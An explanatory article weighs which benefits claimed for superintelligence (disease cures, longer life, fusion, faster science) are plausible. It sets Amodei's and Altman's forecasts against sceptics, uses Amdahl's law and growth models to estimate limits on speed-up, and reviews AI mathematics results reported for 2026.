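# Fusion power, cures and other large benefits claimed for superintelligence: which are plausible and which are hype

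## What benefits are claimed, and by whom?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for AI that matches people across most tasks. In 2026 the US administration began calling all AI "Super Intelligence". The heads of the largest AI companies have argued in essays, interviews and presentations to investors that superintelligence, or something a little short of it, will cure most diseases, lengthen life, make energy abundant and speed up economic growth. Their critics mostly accept that AI will matter a great deal, but dispute how quickly and by what route.

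Any such claim raises three separate questions: whether the benefit is possible at all, whether it could come by the date its advocates give, and whether it would reach people at a price that they or their governments can pay. Smallpox is an example of how much the answers can differ. In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox protects against smallpox, so preventing smallpox was possible. Ten years later Thomas Jefferson wrote to him that future nations would know of the disease only from history. Jefferson was right, but he gave no date, and smallpox went on killing people until the 1970s because the vaccine had to reach every place where the virus still spread.

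### Disease and lifespan

The most detailed medical forecast is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. That period would begin with the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

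Amodei bases the figure on an estimate that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. The discovery is usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits discovery and that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. He stops short of a hundredfold increase because, among other limits, experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of a hundred years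 in one.

From this he draws up a list, which he expects to be wrong in its details:

- Medicine can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease.
- Cancer deaths and new cancer cases fall by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult cancers may persist.
- Alzheimer's disease becomes preventable, while damage already done may be very hard to reverse.
- Doctors can probably cure most mental illness.
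- Treatment improves for most other conditions, heart disease and diabetes among them.
- The human lifespan doubles, to about 150 years.

Amodei is more guarded about how widely these benefits will spread. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. He calls 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario" and says it won't happen by default.

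Amodei returned to these claims several times in 2026, and his wording changed more than his timeline. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further off. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In November he went further in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing (reported by TechSpot in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (transcribed by Reece in *Disease relics*, 2026).

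On its most aggressive assumptions, the 2024 essay put the changes 7 to 12 years ahead, which means 2031 to 2036. The new deadline falls at the end of that range. But the essay's timeline started only once powerful AI arrived, while the new one drops that condition and starts in 2026. Heart disease, which the essay listed among conditions with better treatment, is now listed among those that will vanish.

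In another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei added a condition that the investor clip leaves out, regulatory reform. He wrote that a drug candidate typically spends 7 to 8 years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and that without reform a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the system. In an August 2026 post, quoted in The New World's diary column *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026), he also wrote that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that the remedy was "actually curing cancer".

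Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Asked whether he meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". He was speaking of AI as a scientific tool, and his claim does not depend on superintelligence. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he estimated that AGI was five to eight years away and said that current systems still lacked consistency and long-term planning.

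Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who joined Google in 2012, makes the boldest claim about ageing. Around the publication of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he said that people would reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when each year of research would add at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. As long as that continued, people need not die of old age, though accidents could still kill them. His forecast relies on AI reaching human level by 2029, a date he has given since 1999, and on such AI speeding up biotechnology. Amodei is more cautious, suggesting that a lifespan of 150 might make escape velocity reachable, if biology permits it at all.

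### Energy, physics and abundance

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claims a wider range of benefits than Amodei but says less about how they would come about. In his September 2024 blog post "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that this could mean anything from about five and a half years (2,000 days) to nearly fourteen (5,000 days), or between 2030 and 2038. Altman also wrote that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering "all of physics" would happen incrementally and eventually seem commonplace.

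In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman argues that human progress has long been limited by intelligence and energy, meaning ideas and the ability to carry them out. He expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and says that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. He describes several feedback loops that would drive this. AI speeds up AI research, and robots run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres, until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of the electricity it uses. Altman sets two conditions. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, which he defines as reliably getting AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term. They must then make superintelligence cheap and keep any one person, company or country from holding too much of it.

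Altman has brought forward his date for superintelligence. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Deepali (2026), in *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, reported his caution that the forecast might be wrong and his standard for superintelligence, which was systems that outperform chief executives and leading research scientists. In November he told an audience in Abu Dhabi that AI was already "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists, a remark Landymore (2026) reported with some scorn in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*.

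Sam Altman said in 2025 that AI running on 10 gigawatts of computing power, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, might "figure out how to cure cancer". In October 2026 he hoped for something smaller, a candidate treatment for one major disease within a couple of years. He acknowledged in the interview reported in EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) that the candidate would still need testing and review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

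Altman made more large claims six weeks later. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes a podcast of 6 December in which he said that humanity stood "on the eve of the singularity", that the common cold would "just be over", and that future models might design nanobots and space elevators. He gave no firm dates for these, and acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how far AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data scarce. He also called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself, which would affect every date above if governments adopted them.

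In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that "fusion's gonna work" within the next few years, thanks to Helion, a company he then chaired and was a main investor in (Fortune, 2025). He based that forecast on Helion's own machine, without assuming any help from superintelligence.

### Which claims can be checked

The claims differ a good deal in the kind of AI they assume and in how plainly events could refute them.

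| Claim | AI it assumes | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | "Powerful AI": very many fast copies, each above the level of top experts | 5–10 years after it arrives; 2031–2036 if it arrives in 2026 | Cancer deaths and cases far from a 95% fall, once people agree that powerful AI has arrived |
| Amodei, November 2026: four groups of disease become "relics" | Not stated | Before November 2036 | Any of the four still common |
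| Hassabis, 2025: the end of disease | AI as a scientific tool | About 2035 | Major diseases still common, though "maybe" and "or so" leave room |
| Kurzweil, 2024: longevity escape velocity | Human-level AI by 2029 | Early 2030s | Death rates in old age falling no faster than before |
| Altman, February 2026: early superintelligence | Superintelligence itself | End of 2028 | Unclear: nobody has an agreed measure of "intellectual capacity" |
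| Altman, October 2026: a candidate treatment | Successors of present models | About 2028 | No candidate, though finding one is only an early step |
| Altman, 2024–2026: all of physics, space colonies, nanobots | Superintelligence | None firm | Nothing, at any particular date |
| Altman, 2025: working fusion | None | "Next few years" | No working machine by about 2030 |

Amodei's 2026 statement to investors is the easiest of the large claims to test, because it names the diseases and sets a limit. His claim about doubling the human lifespan is among the hardest. He notes in a footnote that people might achieve this within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it, since nobody would have had time to live to 150.

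Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth rates greatly, which would show up in national accounts. Altman said in December that AI is so "massively deflationary" that gross domestic product might fall while people's lives improve. On his view, weak growth figures would not count against the promise of abundance, which makes that promise harder to test.

### The sceptical position

Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, and other doctors immediately called the timeline in Amodei's November video impossible, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, also objected to the timeline, saying that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), he called the idea of curing mental illness that quickly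 "absolute fantasy".

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general theory of why the dates should be late. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, whose arrival breaks with all earlier history. They present their view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

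Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly rests on a distinction between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting them adopted. Methods can improve very fast while adoption is slow, because adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Factories, for instance, got little productivity from electric power for nearly forty years after the first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect extra caution where mistakes can kill, and they think it is justified. For example, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis turned out to miss two thirds of cases. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects of AI to unfold over decades.

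They are also wary of the word "superintelligence". They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans owe most of theirs to tools and institutions rather than the unaided brain. In their view, people who use AI will therefore grow more capable along with it. They also doubt that many real tasks resemble chess, where machines have far surpassed human players. For example, they expect the unpredictability of events to limit any election forecaster, however clever.

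Amodei's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the headlines suggest. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little, and he concedes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly very capable AI could find ways around the obstacles. He thinks it could invent better experiments, help to reform clinical trials and plan the distribution of medicines, all within a few years, while they think institutions set the pace of most of this work.

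Narayanan and Kapoor have since answered their critics. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. That November they wrote an article for the magazine *Asterisk* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that it will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning roughly a system that can do everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree about how likely that is, and about how much of the world's work would be held up by slower processes even if it happened.

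## How much can better thinking speed up the physical world?

A very capable AI would still have to wait for slower processes wherever a project needs something besides thought. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes this using the economic idea of marginal returns to factors of production, such as labour, land and capital. The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from one more unit of it, and it can fall almost to nothing when something else runs short. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

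### What limits the returns to intelligence

Of the five limits Amodei lists, the most important for medicine and engineering is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A project such as curing cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time that extra intelligence cannot reduce.

Researchers may also lack data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

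Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors grew tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three weeks.

Human institutions also limit the speed of progress, because laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments take time to change. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to save time. He cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Physical law sets the final limits, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

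Amodei regards only physical law as an absolute limit. He expects the other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first but less over time, as AI finds ways around many of them, for instance by learning from cell cultures what now requires live animals, or by designing instruments to collect missing data. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the smarter system will face the same limits.

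### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing gives a first estimate of the speed-up, which Amodei's list does not include. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to any project in which only some steps get faster.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI speeds up steps that fill a fraction p of that time and makes them s times as fast, so they now take p/s. The remaining steps still take 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new one:

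S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-year project consists of nine years of reading, calculating and planning and one year of experiments, then p, the share of the time spent thinking, is 0.9. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as the researchers finishes the nine years' work in about 33 days, but the experiments still take a year. The speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. If experiments fill five of the ten years, p is 0.5 and the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2.

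A faster AI hardly improves on this. As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An AI that is 10 times as fast as people speeds up a field 9.2 times if thinking takes 99% of the time, but it has to be 100 times as fast to do the same where thinking takes 90%. Shortening the slow step also helps more than speeding up the fast one. In the project with one year of experiments, making the AI a million times as fast as people, instead of 100 times, raises the speed-up from 9.2 to just under 10. Leaving the AI at 100 times and cutting the experiments to six months raises it to 17.

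Pure mathematics comes close to the bottom row of the table, because a computer can both search for an answer and check it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, which asks how many points a network can have if each point has a limited number of links and can reach any other in a limited number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public list of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and early October 2026 they entered 192 new records, covering 80 of those versions. This abrupt rise coincided with the arrival of AI systems able to do such work.

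*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists among its assumptions a fixed division between the part that extra processors speed up and the part they do not. This is a weakness when the formula is applied to science, because scientists can redesign a project to need fewer or shorter experiments, and an AI might do so too. The ceilings of 10 and 2 therefore hold for research as people organise it now.

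### Where does the 90% come from?

A ceiling of ten is close to the speed-up Amodei expects in biology. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, connects the two. Liang divides any task into routine decisions, which an AI agent can make from what it already knows, and novel ones, which need human judgement. The novel share is 1 − p in Amdahl's formula. If about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the one before, the speed-up cannot exceed ten, and a century of progress takes about a decade.

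Liang gives no measurement to support the 90% figure, such as a survey of how scientists spend their time, and the studies cited for the wider model mostly concern software developers using the tools of 2024 and 2025. The result is sensitive to this figure. If 80% of the work were routine, the maximum speedup would be 5 times and a century of progress would take 20 years, while at 95% the maximum would be 20 times and the century would take five years. Liang's calculation is useful for showing what Amodei's timescale would require, but it isn't independent evidence for that timescale.

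The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because Liang and Amodei disagree about which step is slow. Liang expects AI to speed up running assays and screening compounds while insight lags behind, whereas Amodei expects AI to supply the insight while experiments lag. Liang also concedes that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of successive insights in a few days. Insight would then no longer be the slow step, and the ceiling of ten would no longer apply. The remaining limit would be the waiting time for experiments, which Liang leaves out of the model but accepts may matter most in drug discovery.

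Liang names developments that would undermine the theory, including AI that learns during a task, so that fewer decisions are new to it, and AI that explores a subject and verifies novel results without human help. Liang thought the second was plausible in mathematics. By October 2026 OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of its results. DeBardeleben notes that many of them include proofs that a computer can check. The novelty bottleneck has thus already been overcome in mathematics, where results are easiest to check, but it is harder to overcome in experimental science.

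### The case for a century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that once AI can do the thinking part of research, the world will more likely than not make over a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. They compare the research effort that AI could supply with the effort that such a decade would require.

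MacAskill and Moorhouse first consider how quickly the supply of research effort could grow. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. By their estimate, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow AI to do 25 times as much work each year as the year before. They then project research effort over the ten years after AI contributes as much thinking to research as all human researchers combined. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI research effort rises only fivefold a year, which still makes it about ten million times larger after a decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI also improves its own software, and the increase is a hundred trillion-fold.

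To estimate how much effort they need, they use an equation from the economics of growth. With R for research effort and A for the level of technology, it reads:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant, and economists measure A by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, which means that 100 times as many researchers do about 30 times as much research in a year. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, allows for researchers finding the easiest ideas first. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows steadily at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A hundred years of growth at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

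Fitting the same progress into ten years means raising the growth rate tenfold. Because of duplication, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas ten times as quickly, so effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that adds a further factor of about 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it must double roughly every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario it grows ten-million-fold, which under this equation yields more than 300 years of progress.

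MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in thinking another tenfold, to 10,000-fold, because research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. In a footnote they support the adjustment with a second formula, in which research effort equals C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from American figures in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If P does not grow, their equations require about 7,000 times as much thinking over the decade, so 10,000 is a reasonable allowance within the model. Their conservative estimate of the increase in the supply of thinking is ten-billion-fold in the text but ten-million-fold in the table. Even the smaller figure is a thousand times the requirement.

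The second formula is weak because it lets thinking replace equipment without limit. With ten million times as much thinking and no extra microscopes or technicians, it gives about 80,000 times as much research. Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold or perhaps a hundredfold gain here. The 70% share describes how laboratories spent money when thinking was scarce, and nobody has data on what happens when it is ten million times as plentiful. Some economic models of growth instead treat physical work as a bottleneck and give much lower figures.

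MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this in another footnote, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In this scenario, a growing population of AI researchers first takes the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. Eventually only experiments that must be done in sequence remain, and extra researchers add less and less. If progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten million-fold increase in effort lifts the growth rate of technology to about 20% a year. That exceeds the target of 15%, ten times the 1.5% they use in this calculation, but the calculation ignores the fact that easy ideas get used up. With that included, they write, the case "no longer seems clear".

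Even if they are right, a century of progress need not include any particular benefit. They note that average progress across fields could reach that level with none in medicine or high-energy particle physics, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They expect slower gains in drug development. Their argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that technology in general would speed up than to Amodei's claims about disease.

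### Thinking without experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, criticizes all such forecasts as "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no one could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it does not contain the answer. Experiments give contradictory results that call for further experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

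Kelly also doubted that AI would surpass people at everything, but this argument does not depend on that doubt. He accepts that a very intelligent AI would speed up discovery significantly, but rejects the idea that answers would follow within a day or a year of its arrival. His view is closer to Amodei's than his mockery of "a superhuman AI god" suggests. But Kelly goes too far in claiming that the literature holds no answers of this kind. Biologists had the facts about CRISPR for decades before anyone saw their use, and nobody knows how many similar discoveries could be made from published work.

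DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, grants the optimists' premise that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer, and asks what would then limit science. He agrees that it would help if such an AI were also better at choosing what to study and at judging results, but points out that it cannot reason from a measurement that nobody has made. Accelerators would still have limited beam time, and laboratories could still synthesise only so many materials.

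MacAskill and Moorhouse report an estimate from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that the effective number of researchers has risen about twentyfold since 1930 while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate. Each researcher therefore contributes about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as in 1930. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) also describes progress as appearing to slow despite rapid growth in publications and data.

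MacAskill and Moorhouse take their value for β from the same research, so their estimate already includes the diminishing returns that a sceptic would point to. On their figures, research effort must grow about ninefold with each doubling of technology to keep up the same growth rate, and ten million times more effort would be enough for several doublings. They also mention work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) suggesting that about half of the apparent waste from duplication arises because researchers' average ability falls as the profession expands. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, so progress could be faster than the equation implies.

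The historical record is also a poor guide for a reason that favours the sceptics. The researchers who joined the profession after 1930 had laboratories, technicians and instruments, so the record shows what twenty times as much research of every kind achieved. AI would add an enormous amount of thinking but, at first, little else, and the record doesn't show what extra thinking alone would achieve.

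### Ways around the slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay as they are, but simulation could replace some of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this in materials science, robotics, biochemistry and the study of how drugs move through the body. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce as many protein structures as the AI system AlphaFold predicted in one year.

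Kelly replies that a simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and that researchers must still check it against the real thing, at the real thing's speed. But a simulation can leave out a lot and still be reliable. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that omit nearly everything about the Moon, because they know which details don't affect the result. Biologists often don't know which details of a cell they can omit. *Scaling Science* (2026) notes that programs used to screen protein designs still handle flexible parts poorly, including the loops that antibodies use to bind their targets, and can pass designs that fail in reality.

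Simulation therefore helps mainly by discarding weak candidates before anyone tests them. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the schedule of the measuring instrument has room for only two. The simulations have saved much laboratory work, but the programme still has to make and measure the materials. Even if the agents had proposed ten million compositions, the programme could still have measured only two.

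Another reply is to run many experiments at once. This raises the number of results per year without making any single result arrive sooner, so it suits a field with many independent questions. Amodei thinks most of biology's major discoveries may be independent. That is why he can imagine a thousand years of progress in ten years, which needs more projects running side by side, but not a hundred years of progress in one, which needs each project to finish sooner.

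Researchers can sometimes finish a series of experiments sooner by running them in parallel, but the number of experiments they must run rises steeply. Suppose a project needs five one-year experiments in a row, each with two possible results that call for different next steps. To finish in one year, the researchers must run every experiment that might be needed, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments. If each experiment had ten possible results, they would need 11,111. They cannot run experiments in parallel when one produces something that the next one uses, such as a new strain of mice.

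Better-chosen experiments could bring a larger gain. Amodei suggests that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second can focus on the main questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists better hypotheses and fewer experiments among the ways more capable AI might get past bottlenecks. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that when experiments are scarce and thinking is plentiful, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best experiments.

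Better thinking can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to find an answer, but only up to a limit. In an idealised case, exactly one of 1,000 possible explanations is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, while a researcher who can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only ten. No researcher, however clever, can guarantee an answer with nine yes-or-no results, because nine such results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Guaranteeing an answer in fewer than ten experiments requires an instrument that reports more than yes or no, which is one reason to take seriously Amodei's view that new measuring tools drive progress in biology.

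Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, and AI is not yet dependable at choosing among them. DeBardeleben cites an August 2026 test in which language models ranked published scientific hypotheses. The best method beat simply asking a model to judge, but was still far from reliable. He also warns that every project in a programme can look sensible while all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so he recommends reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

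Robot laboratories are meant to reduce more ordinary delays. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes research that stalls while people analyse data, plan the next experiment or arrange access to equipment. It suggests that research could move a hundred times faster if AI agents and robots took over this work. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the steps that cannot be sped up take at most 1% of the original time, or about five weeks of a ten-year programme. Some work in chemistry may meet that condition, but a study that follows animals for a year does not.

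Automation has already produced gains below that level. Reported speed-ups for laboratory tasks range from 1.7-fold to about 40-fold, according to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025). The 40-fold speed-up came from a chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once. DeBardeleben expects robot laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise samples, procedures and instruments, and less in fields that depend on large shared facilities, expeditions or one-time events.

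With all of these methods, people must still authorise any action based on a result. DeBardeleben argues that AI can prepare and challenge a risk assessment, but that a person or institution with the proper authority must accept the remaining risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. A key meeting on its emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because the US Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster analysis of the trial data would not have shortened that notice period.

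## What has AI already achieved in science?

In 2026 AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It did much worse that year on open-ended projects, where part of the work is deciding what counts as a good answer.

AI's progress in mathematics was very fast. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have reached any one of those results in a few months. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 major open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity by Lance Fortnow,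 a theoretical computer scientist. Fortnow thought that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved under a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Many of the 2026 proofs use Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that software is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Translating a major proof into Lean used to take a team of volunteers, but AI can now both find the proof and translate it.

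The most famous of the new results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula's estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of what is now called the Riemann zeta function. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, the function's behaviour is closely tied to the pattern of the primes. According to the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line.

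In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a full proof. He had guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is therefore only indirect evidence of what an AI can do without an expert's help.

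Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Volunteers checked it within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as already written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

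Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reported that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis required AI to invent a method and prove how fast it is. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver receives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether any setting of the variables meets them all. With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better, so that for some fixed number c above zero every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the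 running time of OpenAI's method. Leaving out a much smaller factor, it is

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. Per variable, the exponent is C × log log n / √(log n). This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c that anyone might choose, and the hypothesis is false.

However, the exponent per variable shrinks very slowly. Going from a million variables to a trillion cuts it by only about a tenth, and halving it from its value at a million would take more variables than the observable universe has atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles. The discovery matters mostly to theorists, who had relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard.

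The Yang–Mills result has more to do with physics. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use for every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by 4 gravitons, explains that physicists calculate with it using well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had shown that the full theory rests on consistent axioms. OpenAI's AI proved this in October 2026 for the pure theory, which covers the particles that carry a force but not the matter they act on. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Nobody has yet proved the other half, that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

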